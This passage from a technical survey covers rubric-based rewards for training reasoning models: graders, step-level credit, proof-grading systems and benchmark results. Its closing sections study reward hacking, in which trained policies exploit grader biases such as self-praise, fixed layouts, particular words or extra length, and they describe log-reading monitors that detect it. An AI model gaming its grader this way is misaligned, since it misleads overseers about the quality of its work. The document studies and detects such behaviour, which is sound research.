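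A rubric can also give different scores to a group of solutions whose answers are all right or all wrong, which an outcome reward can't do. *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured how often scores differed within a group, using physics problems with images and a rubric that gave points for correctness, the physical principle, the units and the reasoning. With the full rubric, scores differed in 89% of groups for one model and 95% for another, compared with 28% and 39% for correctness alone.

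The extra signal didn't make the models more accurate. Getting a signal from more groups helps only if the signal favors better solutions, and within a group, the points for principles and units correlated only weakly with correctness (between 0.24 and 0.42). The reasoning points correlated much more strongly (0.64 and 0.72), but adding them didn't improve accuracy either.

### A fixed grader or a changing one

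Mang and colleagues kept both the rubrics and the RRM fixed, so a score of 7 meant the same at step 200 as at step 1. But a fixed rubric can undervalue new kinds of sound argument, and it can become less informative during training, because a criterion that every rollout meets no longer distinguishes between them.

DeepSeekMath-V2 dealt with this by retraining the grader between rounds. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (Sheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead kept the grader fixed and changed the rubrics. The policy solves mathematics problems and writes criteria for judging the solutions, and a separate model checks which solutions meet each criterion. The method keeps a criterion only if some solutions meet it and others don't, and if meeting it correlates above 0.2 with a right answer. The reward is +1 or −1 for the answer plus up to 1 for the reasoning,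 as in the last column of the table. The policy is also rewarded for the share of its criteria that pass the test, which encourages it to keep finding new ones.

This beat training on outcomes alone, but the test for keeping a criterion is poorly suited to catching false positives. Suppose a criterion requires a proof that no other solution exists. Four of eight rollouts have the right answer, and only one of those four includes the proof. If no rollout with a wrong answer includes it, the correlation between meeting the criterion and having the right answer is 0.38, and the method keeps the criterion. If one does, the correlation is zero and the method drops the criterion, even though a marker would want to check for the proof. If all eight answers are right, the correlation is undefined, so the method can't separate sound solutions from lucky ones.

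It is also unclear how much updating the rubrics helps. *EvoRubric* (2026) compared fixed rubrics with rubrics that an outside model kept updating, on open-ended writing and question answering. Fixed rubrics averaged 52.9 and updated ones 53.2 in one set of experiments, and 59.05 and 59.07 in the other. These differences are smaller than the variation between training runs on most of the individual tests. For a run of 200 steps like the RRM's, a fixed rubric is probably enough.

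### What the RRM changed on AIME 2024

To test the RRM as a reward, Mang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice for 200 steps, once with an outcome reward and once with rubric scores. The problems and all other settings were the same. They had both models write many solutions to each AIME 2024 problem and calculated two measures. Standard Pass@N is the share of problems for which at least one of N solutions has the right answer. Verified Pass@N also requires Gemini-2.5-Pro to accept the reasoning in that solution. For this check, they gave Gemini the correct answer but not the rubric.

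| AIME 2024, N = 1,024 | Outcome reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Pass@N | 57.9% | 83.9% |
| Verified Pass@N | 26.7% | 62.6% |
| Difference | 31.2 points | 21.3 points |

With 1,024 attempts per problem, the standard measure is a poor test of ability. Guessing at random among the 1,000 possible AIME answers would score about 64%, more than the outcome-trained model did. The verified measure, which is much harder to pass by guessing, rose by 36 points.

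AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the verified scores correspond to solving 8 problems and nearly 19. If the models had attempted separate samples of problems, the margin of error on the difference would be about 23 points either way. Both attempted the same problems, which should make the comparison more precise. The choice of problems is therefore unlikely to explain the whole 36-point gain, but the true gain could be much smaller or larger. Mang and colleagues don't report repeating either training run, so the variation between runs is unknown.

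The outcome-trained model is also a weak baseline in that it had only the correct answers to learn from. The other policy had indirect help from Gemini, which may account for part of the gain.

Xie and colleagues found a much smaller benefit when they used a rubric score for the whole response. They compared it with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that here used only an outcome reward. For an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks was 69.0% with the rubric score and 67.3% with DAPO. For a 32-billion-parameter model, it was 73.1% and 72.3%. These figures measure the accuracy of typical attempts, not the best of 1,024, and don't take the reasoning into account. They suggest that a large gain in Verified Pass@1024 doesn't imply a large gain in typical accuracy.

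### One lucky verdict in a thousand

Verified Pass@1024 needs only one accepted solution per problem, and Gemini accepts about 3% of flawed ones. If a policy reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning 50 times, and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of those solutions is

1 − (1 − 0.03)^50 ≈ 78%

The judge can therefore credit either model with a problem that the model never solved soundly. This may inflate the outcome-trained model's score more, because Gemini missed 8 of its 152 flaws, compared with 1 of 153 for the other model. At those rates, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance in 50 attempts would be 93% for the outcome-trained model and 28% for the other. The true gain would then be larger than the reported one, but the rates are very rough because they are based on eight mistakes and one mistake.

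If Gemini's errors as a judge were fully independent, the outcome-trained model would probably have scored higher. On about nine of the 30 problems, the model found the right answer at least once, but Gemini never accepted its reasoning. Perhaps the model reached those answers only a few times. With five flawed attempts instead of 50, the chance that Gemini wrongly accepts at least one is 14%. Or perhaps the model kept making the same obvious mistake, and Gemini caught it every time. If so, the inflation comes mainly from problems where the model's reasoning has a subtle flaw that Gemini tends to miss.

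Human markers could settle much of this with little work. Gemini accepted at least one solution on about 8 problems for one model and perhaps 20 for the other, so the markers could read a few accepted solutions for each problem to see how many the models had really solved.

### Fewer miracle steps, more harmless slips

Mang and colleagues also compared the kinds of flaw in right-answer solutions. They give the numbers for four of the six kinds:

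| Kind of flaw | Outcome reward | Rubric reward | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 | −71% |
| Neglected operational preconditions | 232 | 113 | −51% |
| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 | −22% |
| Outcome irrelevance | 67 | 118 | +76% |

The last row covers errors that don't affect the answer, like the mistaken final check in the reflection problem. Mang and colleagues attribute the rise to more detailed working, which gives the model more chances to make small mistakes. That is plausible, and the extra mistakes would be worth accepting if the other three rows were accurate.

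But the counts leave out flawed solutions with perfect rubric scores, which the reward can't correct. This is reasonable for measuring how well the policy learned from the reward, but it understates how often the policy still reasons badly. Training on rubric scores also pushes the policy toward perfect scores, so the exclusion probably removes more flawed solutions from the rubric-trained model's count than from the other model's. If each model wrote 100 flawed solutions, and 10 of the other model's and 40 of the rubric-trained model's had perfect scores, the count would fall from 90 to 60 with no change in the number of flawed solutions.

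The solutions that people labelled offer a check, because that sample doesn't leave out perfect scores:

| Right-answer solutions checked by people | Outcome reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 251 | 304 |
| Flawed | 152 | 153 |
| Share flawed | 38% | 33% |

Both models wrote almost the same number of flawed solutions. The share of flawed solutions fell by four percentage points, which could easily be chance, and Gemini flagged nearly the same share for both models (46% and 45%). The rubric-trained model wrote 21% more sound solutions, if both models made the same number of attempts. It also reached right answers on 139 problems, compared with 121 for the other model. The additional problems were probably harder, so the share of flawed solutions may have fallen further on the problems that both models could answer.

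The drop in miracle steps is more convincing than the drop in flaws overall. If the exclusion alone explained it, more than 70% of the rubric-trained model's miracle steps would have to be in solutions with perfect scores. That is unlikely, because miracle steps are a serious flaw and the rubrics require a link between steps. The evidence fits a policy that makes fewer unsupported jumps and solves more problems with sound reasoning, but still gives a flawed argument for about a third of its right answers.

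### QED-Nano: rubric rewards for proofs

Proof problems have no final answer to check, so the whole reward has to come from the grader's score. Qu and colleagues used such a reward to train QED-Nano, which they released in April 2026. Gemini 3 Pro wrote seven-point marking schemes for about 5,000 olympiad problems, in the format Ma and colleagues developed for ProofBench. A version of the grading setup in Hugging Face's *QED Math Environment* rescales the seven-point score before using it as a reward.

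Qu and colleagues chose a grader by testing how well each candidate compared proofs of the same problem. For each problem, they subtracted the grader's average score from each of its scores and did the same with the reference scores. The error was the average difference between the two sets of results. Scoring every proof of a problem too high by the same amount therefore doesn't add to the error, just as it makes no difference under GRPO.

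Qu and colleagues first compared five prompts on 438 solutions that people had marked, using GPT-OSS-20B with medium reasoning effort. The error ranged from 1.21 points with the best prompt, a strict version of ProofGrader's, to 1.57 with the worst. Ma and colleagues had found that strict grading made their models worse at ranking proofs, so the best choice seems to depend on the model. The wording of the two strict prompts also differs. Qu and colleagues describe theirs as rejecting solutions that depart from the marking scheme, but it also includes an instruction to give equivalent credit for other valid methods.

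They then compared models and reasoning budgets on solutions to 60 of their training problems:

| Grader | Error with the marking scheme | Error with a reference solution as well |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 1.19 | 1.26 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 1.17 | 1.19 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 1.16 | 1.24 |

More reasoning or a model six times as large reduced the error by at most 0.03 points, so they used the cheapest option. They also left out the reference solution, because including it made all three graders slightly worse. But the reference scores came from Gemini 3 Pro, which had also written the marking schemes. The table therefore shows which grader agrees most closely with Gemini, and it wouldn't reveal errors that Gemini shares.

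For training, Qu and colleagues removed the problems that the starting model already solved at least 70% of the time and those it never solved. The policy wrote 16 proofs of each remaining problem, because with 16 attempts only 2% to 3% of problems had no successful proof. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on 7,500 proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2. The two stages contributed very differently:

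| Stage | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the starting model | 20.4% | 19.5% |
| After fine-tuning on DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs | 39.5% | 33.3% |
| After reinforcement learning with rubric rewards (QED-Nano) | 40.0% | 44.9% |
| QED-Nano with a large search for each problem | 56.9% | 62.6% |

On IMO-ProofBench, nearly all of the improvement before the search came from imitating a much larger model. Rubric rewards added half a point, well within the uncertainty of the scores. On ProofBench they added 11.6 points. The gain may be larger there because the training rubrics were in ProofBench's format, which could have taught the policy to write proofs that score well under that kind of marking scheme. But that wouldn't explain why its accuracy on a separate set of olympiad problems with final answers also rose by ten points, even though no reward depended on final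 answers.

During reinforcement learning, the policy also worked in several rounds, carrying a summary of its progress from each round to the next. This taught it to use longer searches. Qu and colleagues don't report how the fine-tuned model performs with the same large search, so the final row combines the effects of fine-tuning, rubric rewards, practice with summaries and about 22 times as many tokens per problem.

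Gemini 3 Pro also marked the benchmark results. An experienced human marker read a sample of the proofs and agreed with Gemini's marks on most problems, although Gemini's were sometimes slightly higher. The one large disagreement was over a proof of Problem 2 from the 2025 IMO, which the human marker rejected because of an algebraic error and too many gaps.

### Nemotron: no rubric for each problem

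The Nemotron system that reached the gold-medal threshold at the 2026 IMO also learned from graded proofs, but its reward didn't use a rubric for each problem. The reward followed DeepSeekMath-V2's, with its general three-level standard but without the part for self-grading:

reward = format × proof score

NVIDIA's model card *Nemotron 3 Labs Ultra Math RL* (September 2026) describes the training data as 9,597 prompts that ask for a rigorous solution and a self-evaluation. The card doesn't mention marking schemes.

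A three-level score gives less information about a failed proof than a seven-point scheme. Moshkov and colleagues partly made up for this by keeping only problems that the starting model had solved in one, two or three of four attempts, so that a group of 16 new attempts would usually contain both good and bad proofs. They also skipped groups in which every proof earned the same reward.

Only one of the system's three models went through this training. On 30 development problems worth 210 points, it scored 180 when it wrote, checked and revised its own proofs, compared with 162 for the model it started from. A jury of three models from other companies graded the proofs.

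Better checking may account for part of that gain. In a separate test, each model judged each proof eight times and accepted it only if all eight verdicts were favourable. The starting model accepted 31.6% of the incorrect proofs, and the trained model accepted 12.4%. But the trained model also rejected 64.2% of the correct proofs, up from 22.8%. Training had rewarded the model only for the proofs it wrote, so the stricter judging was a side effect.

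The Nemotron result shows that reinforcement learning on proofs can work without problem-specific rubrics when the policy is very large (550 billion parameters). It doesn't show whether rubrics would have improved the result. Most of the 9,597 problems came from a website where people post solutions, so it should be possible to write marking schemes for many of them and repeat the training with a grader that uses those schemes.

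## Scoring the whole solution or each step

Most of the methods so far reduce the grader's judgement to one number, whether the grader uses a seven-point marking scheme or a three-level standard, and this loses a lot of information. Qu and colleagues prompted their grader to identify where in the proof the policy carried out each part of the marking scheme and how many points that part deserves. The grader then adds up the points, and only the total reaches the policy.

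GRPO gives every token in a solution the same advantage. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) reports that this adds noise, because each token's update depends on the contributions of all the other tokens as well as its own. PPO, which Mang and colleagues used to train their policy, is less affected. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that PPO estimates a separate advantage for each token. But its value network has to learn which steps mattered from final scores alone.

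A single score for the whole solution penalizes a good opening step when the solution later fails and rewards it when the solution succeeds. The score is a noisy measure of that step but not a biased one, because over enough rollouts the average reflects how much the step helps. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions about the data, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps, up to polynomial factors in the length of the solution. Those factors can still be large. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) calculates that checking steps reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of n/ln n for a chain of n steps, which is about 3 for 5 steps, 6.7 for 20 and 21.7 for 100.

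### How often good and bad steps share a reward

Xie and colleagues measured the problem in a paper dated May 2026. They sampled 1,000 solutions from Qwen3-8B, with its thinking mode off, and had a language model judge each step:

| Final answer | Steps | Solutions | Correct steps | Wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | All correct | 194 | 1,012 | 0 |
| Right | Some wrong | 194 | 566 | 350 |
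| Wrong | All correct | 18 | 101 | 0 |
| Wrong | Some wrong | 591 | 1,521 | 1,630 |

In solutions with a right answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong but would get the same reward as the correct ones. In solutions with a wrong answer, 49.9% of the steps were correct but would be penalised.

Xie and colleagues apply these percentages to any single score for a whole solution, but the percentages hold only if the sign of the advantage follows the final answer. With a graded rubric score, it may not. For example, a solution with a right answer and three bad steps may score below its group's average, and training then discourages all its steps, including the good ones. Still, many solutions, up to 785 in this sample, contain both correct and wrong steps, and a single score can't treat the two differently, even if it comes from a rubric.

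The 49.9% is also too high as a measure of the useful work in failed solutions. The judge checked each step as if all earlier steps were correct, so it marked a valid deduction from a false result as correct. It isn't obvious that a policy should get credit for such steps.

### Giving each step its own reward

Xie and colleagues' alternative uses the rubrics they made by comparing GPT-5's right and wrong attempts. It works in five steps:

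1. The policy writes its solution under numbered headings.
2. A judge, GPT-OSS-20B, decides whether the solution meets each rubric item and names the step that the item concerns.
3. Each SUGGEST or BONUS item that the solution meets adds to that step's reward, and each PITFALL it falls into subtracts from it. Each type of item has a fixed budget, so a longer rubric doesn't offer more reward.
4. For each step number, the training program normalises the rewards across the group, as GRPO does for whole solutions.
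5. Every token in the step gets the result, plus the usual GRPO advantage for the final answer and format.

For a token in step k, this gives

advantage = outcome advantage + (d_k − mean_k) / standard deviation_k

where d_k is the rubric reward for step k of that solution.

Take the earlier problem of finding xy + 1/(xy), where the rubric suggests multiplying the two equations to get 12, expanding the product, and subtracting 2 to get 10. The pitfall is losing the 2 in the expansion. Suppose the policy writes four solutions, each with one step for each suggestion. Leaving out the BONUS item, the advantages are:

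| Solution | Outcome only | Multiply | Expand | Conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct throughout, answers 10 | +1 | +1.58 | +2.00 | +2.73 |
| Loses the 2, answers 12 | −1 | −0.42 | −2.00 | −1.58 |
| Loses the 2 but answers 10 anyway | +1 | +1.58 | 0 | +0.42 |
| Gets 7 for the product, answers 5 | −1 | −2.73 | 0 | −1.58 |

Step rewards reduce the credit given to faulty steps and the penalties given to correct ones, but they don't eliminate either. In the solution that loses the 2 and still answers 10, the correct multiplication now gets most of the credit and the faulty expansion gets none. But the last line, a miracle step, still has a positive advantage because the reward for the right answer outweighs the rubric penalty. The solution that answers 12 is still penalised for multiplying correctly.

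The comparison in step 4 also assumes that steps with the same number serve the same purpose. Some of the solutions that Xie and colleagues publish use Step 1 only to restate the problem, so their Step 2 may contain work that another solution did in Step 1. *FaithMed* (2026), a method for medical reasoning, avoids this problem by comparing only steps that follow similar context and evidence.

Locating the steps is another source of error. On 664 rubric items, the judge agreed with two of the researchers 89.3% of the time about whether a solution met the item. When the judge and the researchers both named a step, they chose the same one 80.7% of the time. When grading was repeated, the judge chose the same step 99.7% of the time, so grading each solution several times wouldn't help much.

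Without the normalisation in step 4, items that every rollout met still earned a reward, and the policy learned to put its entire solution under Step 1. Average accuracy fell from 72.5% to 56.8%. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports a similar collapse caused by a baseline that penalised solutions with more steps.

### What the step rewards changed

Xie and colleagues compared average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks:

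| Training | 8 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4% | 54.6% |
| Outcome reward (DAPO) | 67.3% | 72.3% |
| Rubric score for the whole solution | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| Rubric rewards for each step | 72.5% | 75.8% |

Step rewards beat whole-solution scores by 3.57 points on the smaller model and 2.75 on the larger one, with the same rubrics, judge and training problems. On the smaller model, they also did better when the rubrics contained only SUGGEST items (2.86 points), only PITFALL items (4.28) or only BONUS items (2.89), so the advantage is unlikely to come from a lucky training run. In a separate test on programming problems, step rewards beat whole-solution scores by 0.2 to 1.5 points on each of four benchmarks.

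The reason for the gain is less clear. Xie and colleagues argue that step rewards help most when solutions are long, and the smaller model did improve more on benchmarks with more steps per solution. The larger model doesn't fit this pattern. It gained 6.6 points on Minerva, which had the shortest solutions, and less than one point on AIME 2025, which had the longest. Minerva and OlympiadBench together account for about 85% of its average gain.

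One variant merged the outcome and rubric scores into a single number for each solution, then gave that number only to the tokens in steps that the judge had linked to a rubric item. It averaged 72.1%, just half a point below the full method. If all those steps received the same number, as the description suggests, then most of the gain doesn't depend on telling good steps from bad ones.

Xie and colleagues also checked the reasoning on AIME 2025, using one solution per problem. The share of solutions with a right answer and no wrong steps was 34.5% (10 of 29) with whole-solution scores and 46.7% (14 of 30) with step rewards, a difference of about one standard error. A language model judged the steps. It passed every step in three of the step-trained model's wrong solutions, so it may also have missed flaws in some of the 14.

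The larger change was in self-correction looping, in which a model keeps revising its work without getting anywhere. Xie and colleagues counted a response as looping if it had more than 20 self-correction phrases, restarted at Step 1, repeated a heading, or consisted of more than 10% duplicate paragraphs. They applied this to 960 responses per model:

| Model | Looping | Accuracy when looping | Accuracy otherwise | Self-correction phrases per response |
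|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 56.8% | 25.9% | 16.1% | 0.9 |
| Whole-solution rubric score | 48.1% | 24.2% | 53.4% | 25.4 |
| Step rewards | 26.5% | 42.5% | 52.8% | 14.8 |

They blame the whole-solution score for rewarding visible effort, such as rechecking. But the untrained model looped even more often by this definition, though it rarely used self-correction phrases. Those phrases became common under both kinds of rubric training. The table doesn't include a model trained on outcomes alone, so it can't show whether the rubrics were responsible.

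The two trained models were about equally accurate when they didn't loop. The step-trained model's advantage on AIME 2025 therefore seems to come from looping less and recovering more often when it did loop. In one published example, the model trained on whole-solution scores wrote 30,922 characters on a geometry problem and reached its length limit before answering, while the step-trained model solved it in 6,640. Adding a length penalty to whole-solution scores might provide some of the same benefit.

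Rewarding individual steps can also encourage unhelpful habits. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a model trained to edit videos kept gathering evidence and often stopped before committing to a result. Its step reward rose while its outcome reward fell. Phasing out the step reward partway through training largely solved this, but the final score on three types of task was only slightly higher than with the outcome reward alone (0.568 against 0.559).

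### Keeping one score but moving the credit

A grader can score the whole solution and still direct the reward to particular steps. *DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that use software tools. A judge marks each finished attempt against a rubric and cites the steps behind each verdict. GRPO calculates one advantage for the attempt, and a formula then redistributes it across the steps. If the advantage is positive, steps that met more of their criteria get more of the credit. If it is negative, steps that failed more of them get more of the penalty. The total stays the same, and no step's advantage changes sign.

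Suppose the solution that loses the 2 but answers 10 has an overall advantage of −0.6, and its three steps are equally long. The correct multiplication gets 0, and the other two steps get −0.9 each. This handles the miracle step better than Xie and colleagues' method if the whole-solution score is low enough to make the advantage negative.

Redistribution raised the average success rate from 53.3% to 55.7% with rubrics written for each task during training, but lowered it from 52.7% to 52.0% with one fixed rubric for all tasks. General criteria may be too vague to identify the steps that matter, which would make redistribution more promising for problem-specific rubrics like those of the RRM.

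### Flaws that no step contains

The best argument for a whole-solution score is that some flaws don't belong to any step. Suppose that, in the earlier problem about pairs of positive numbers, five of eight solutions find the one correct pair and prove in Step 3 that it is the only one. The other three find it by trial and stop after Step 2, without this proof. All eight have the right answer, so the outcome advantage is zero.

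Xie and colleagues' judge returns a special code when a solution has no step relevant to a rubric item, so the three incomplete solutions would drop out of the comparison for Step 3. The other five would all get the same reward for it, which normalises to zero, so training would neither reward including the proof nor penalise omitting it. If a whole-solution grader gave the complete solutions 10 and the others 4, the advantages would be +0.77 and −1.29 respectively.

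The judge has a separate code for items that concern the whole solution, but the published formulas assign rewards only to numbered steps, so these items apparently have no effect.

Missing arguments are hard for any judge to notice. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of clinical notes, suggests that this is because an omission leaves no text to point at, and that judges need something concrete to look for. A rubric line can meet that need by requiring, for example, a proof of uniqueness. In Xie and colleagues' sample of 1,000, the judge passed every step in 212 solutions, but 18 of those (8%) had wrong answers. Some of the 18 may have left out a case, or the judge may have missed an ordinary mistake.

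### Do graders judge better step by step?

How a grader examines a solution is separate from how training distributes the reward. Mang and colleagues compared how well the RRM and ReasonFlux-PRM-7B, an existing process reward model, find flawed solutions. At each model's best threshold, the RRM had an F1 score of 0.693 and the PRM had 0.381.

The PRM was a weak baseline. Flagging every solution as flawed would beat its F1 of 0.381 if more than about 24% of the solutions were flawed, and in the sample that people labelled, 38% of the outcome-trained model's solutions were flawed. Like the ordinary Qwen3-4B in the earlier comparison, the PRM also had no rubrics and wasn't trained on Gemini's scores. The result supports using the RRM over this PRM, but it doesn't show that grading whole solutions is better than grading steps.

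Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, made a fairer comparison. (This is a different Mahdavi from the one behind the audit of Olympiad solutions.) They used the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, to judge 429 proofs from ProofBench in both ways, without rubrics. For the step-by-step version, the model divided the proof into steps and judged each one separately, and the proof passed only if every step did. Here a proof counts as sound if experts gave it at least 6 out of 7:

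| Method | Sound proofs accepted | Accepted proofs that are sound | F1 | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proof | 78.5% | 73.6% | 0.760 | 89.1% |
| Step by step | 36.4% | 89.4% | 0.517 | 85.1% |

These rates imply that about 94 of the proofs were sound. Judging whole proofs accepted about 74 of them and 26 flawed ones, while judging each step accepted 34 sound proofs and 4 flawed ones.

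Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the result comes from requiring every step to pass. If a judge wrongly rejects 10% of sound steps, and its errors are independent, a sound ten-step proof has only a 35% chance of passing. Step rewards don't need this rule, because wrongly rejecting one step lowers only that step's reward. The result therefore suggests caution about combining step verdicts into a single pass or fail, but it isn't evidence against step rewards. A stricter prompt for judging whole proofs had a similar effect, with the judge accepting 26% of the sound proofs at 95% precision.

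Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, got better results by requiring the model to expand each step into a more detailed argument, justify every outside theorem, and re-examine any flaw it found before rejecting a proof. In a set of 21 proofs, this method rejected all 10 invalid ones, while an ordinary whole-proof judge rejected 8. It failed to verify 3 of the 11 valid proofs because the model lacked knowledge of conventions that specialists leave unstated. The set is too small to establish an advantage, but it shows that a step-level checker can accept most valid proofs.

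Whole-proof judges have the opposite weakness. *QEDBench* (2026) found that they sometimes identify a fatal error and still give generous partial credit, as if a proof were a collection of separate true statements. Scoring the whole solution helps with flaws in the overall argument only if the grader lowers the score for them.

### A comparison that would decide it

Xie and colleagues' experiment comes closest to a fair test, but it can't separate better credit for individual steps from shorter responses. A better test would grade every solution once, recording which rubric items it met and where, and then use those verdicts in four ways:

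- one score for every token
- the same score, redistributed among the steps as in *DRACO*
- separate rewards for each step
- the same separate rewards, shuffled at random among the steps of each solution

The shuffled version matters most because, if it worked as well as the unshuffled one, the benefit couldn't come from rewarding the right steps. All four versions would need several training runs each and the same length limit, set high enough for solutions to finish.

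Experts who didn't know which model had written a solution would then judge whether it was sound. Detecting a difference as large as the one between 34.5% and 46.7% would take about 250 solutions from each model. Many of the problems should require ruling out other answers or covering every case, because a whole-solution score should have its greatest advantage on those problems.

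## Telling when a model exploits its grader

Whole-solution scores and step rewards both come from a grader that makes mistakes, and training reinforces whatever earns a high score. If the mistakes follow a pattern, the policy can learn to exploit it rather than to reason better, which researchers call reward hacking.

### How a weakness becomes a habit

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split a grader's score into three parts:

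score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise varies at random from one grading to the next, so over many rollouts it doesn't consistently raise the score for any particular way of writing. Bias depends on a feature other than quality, such as a confident tone, and recurs whenever that feature is present. The policy can therefore raise its average score either by improving its work or by increasing the bias. Wang and colleagues define hacking as a rise in average bias while average quality stays the same or falls.

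Under GRPO, a grader bias that raises every score equally cancels out, but one that varies between solutions to the same problem is harmful. Suppose eight solutions all deserve a 6, but two have a feature that earns them 2 extra points. Those two get an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58, just as they would under an outcome reward if only those two were correct. A bonus of half a point would produce the same advantages. Training then makes the feature more common until every solution has it, at which point it no longer affects the advantages.

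A grader that invents errors is especially exposed to this. An incomplete rubric also creates bias, even if the grader applies it perfectly.

### Planting a bias on purpose

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows the true quality of each answer or when hacking began. Wang and colleagues made both measurable by planting a known bias. One judge scored each answer against a rubric, and a second judge checked only for one irrelevant feature. If the feature was present, the policy received an extra 0.5 reward. Their thresholds suggest that quality scores ran from 0 to 1, which would make this a large bonus.

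They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions, with Qwen3.5-27B as both judges. Each run had one of four biases. They dated the start of hacking to the step at which two things had happened: the reward had pulled away from the quality score, and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs:

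| Task | What earned the bonus | Hacking began at step | Odds ratio early in training | Final test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | A fixed layout | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| Instructions | A well-wishing tone | Not seen | – | – |
| Health | A well-wishing tone | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
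| Health | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| Health | A fixed layout | Not seen | – | – |

Without a planted bias, training raised the test score from 31.7 to 33.3 for instructions and from 42.8 to 47.4 for health. All six hacked models scored lower than this, and five ended below the untrained model or within half a point of it.

The odds ratio measures whether good answers had the feature more often than poor ones during the first 60 steps. If 20% of good answers and 10% of poor ones had it, the ratio would be (0.2/0.8) / (0.1/0.9) = 2.25. Within each task, hacking began sooner in runs with a higher ratio, probably because training on quality was already making the feature more common. With three runs in each of two tasks, this order would occur by chance one time in 36, but six runs is a small sample. The order held when Wang and colleagues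 changed the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0.

In both tasks, self-praise appeared last and did the most damage, so a short run could end before it shows up. Mang and colleagues trained their policy for 200 steps, but step counts aren't directly comparable between setups with different batch sizes and learning rates.

A general test can also fail to show the damage. On Arena-Hard, where a language model judges pairs of answers, the model that learned self-praise on the instruction task scored 10.5, and the model trained without a planted bias scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the judge shares the bias.

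### Finding the start of hacking in the logs

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that reads training logs and tries to find when hacking began. It has access to the prompts, rubrics, answers and total rewards, but not the separate quality scores or the planted bias. It compares early answers with late ones, guesses what has changed, and measures how common the change is at different steps to narrow down when it started.

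The better of two versions found hacking in all six runs, with an average error of 20 steps in estimating when it started. Most of this error came from the fixed layout, which spread so gradually that its start was hard to define. A general coding agent using the same language model also found all six, with an average error of 33 steps. Two simpler monitors examined three answers at each of 16 steps without comparing steps, and each missed the hacking in three of the six runs. Showing one of them the rewards didn't help. A polite ending looks normal in a single answer, and the problem is visible only once nearly every answer has one.

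All six runs contained hacking, so these results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The agent also had the complete log, including late answers in which the hacking was obvious. Catching it while it is still spreading would be harder.

### Biases that nobody planted

Scores from ordinary graders can also rise while the quality of the answers falls. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policy's answers to a separate test. The score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave kept rising to 72%. In a run on science questions, the score from Claude fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

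Yang, Guo and colleagues point out that a fixed bias in either judge would only shift its curve up or down, so it couldn't make one curve fall while the other rises. The size of the gap is less informative, because scores from two judges that use the scale differently can diverge even while the policy improves. The second judge's falling score could still be misleading if that judge makes more mistakes on the policy's new style. Here, the late answers were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists, which supports the second judge's falling score.

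In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues used three leading models from different companies to check the individual criteria that the training grader had newly marked as met at each checkpoint. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader on medical questions, the share of these criteria that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

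They also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge and didn't appear in the training grader's score. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers were without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to satisfy the rubric without seeing it. With the weak grader, the difference stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the three models' scores peaked.

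Some problems remained with a stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B. After it was used to train a model on medical questions, judges given the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but the same judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, and under 9% rewarded correctness or avoiding a fault. Marking schemes for proofs partly guard against this with zero-credit items and deductions.

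### Length is the easiest sign to see

A longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion, and length is easy to measure. Liu and colleagues, who developed the two-judge method RaRE, recorded how many answers to 1,000 health questions reached 4,000 characters, roughly the limit in that test:

| Judge used in training | Answers at the limit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 4.2% | 0.266 |
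| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 16.3% | 0.310 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.9% | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76.4% | 0.317 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97.0% | 0.208 |
| GPT-4o-mini, with a length penalty | 0.2% | 0.314 |

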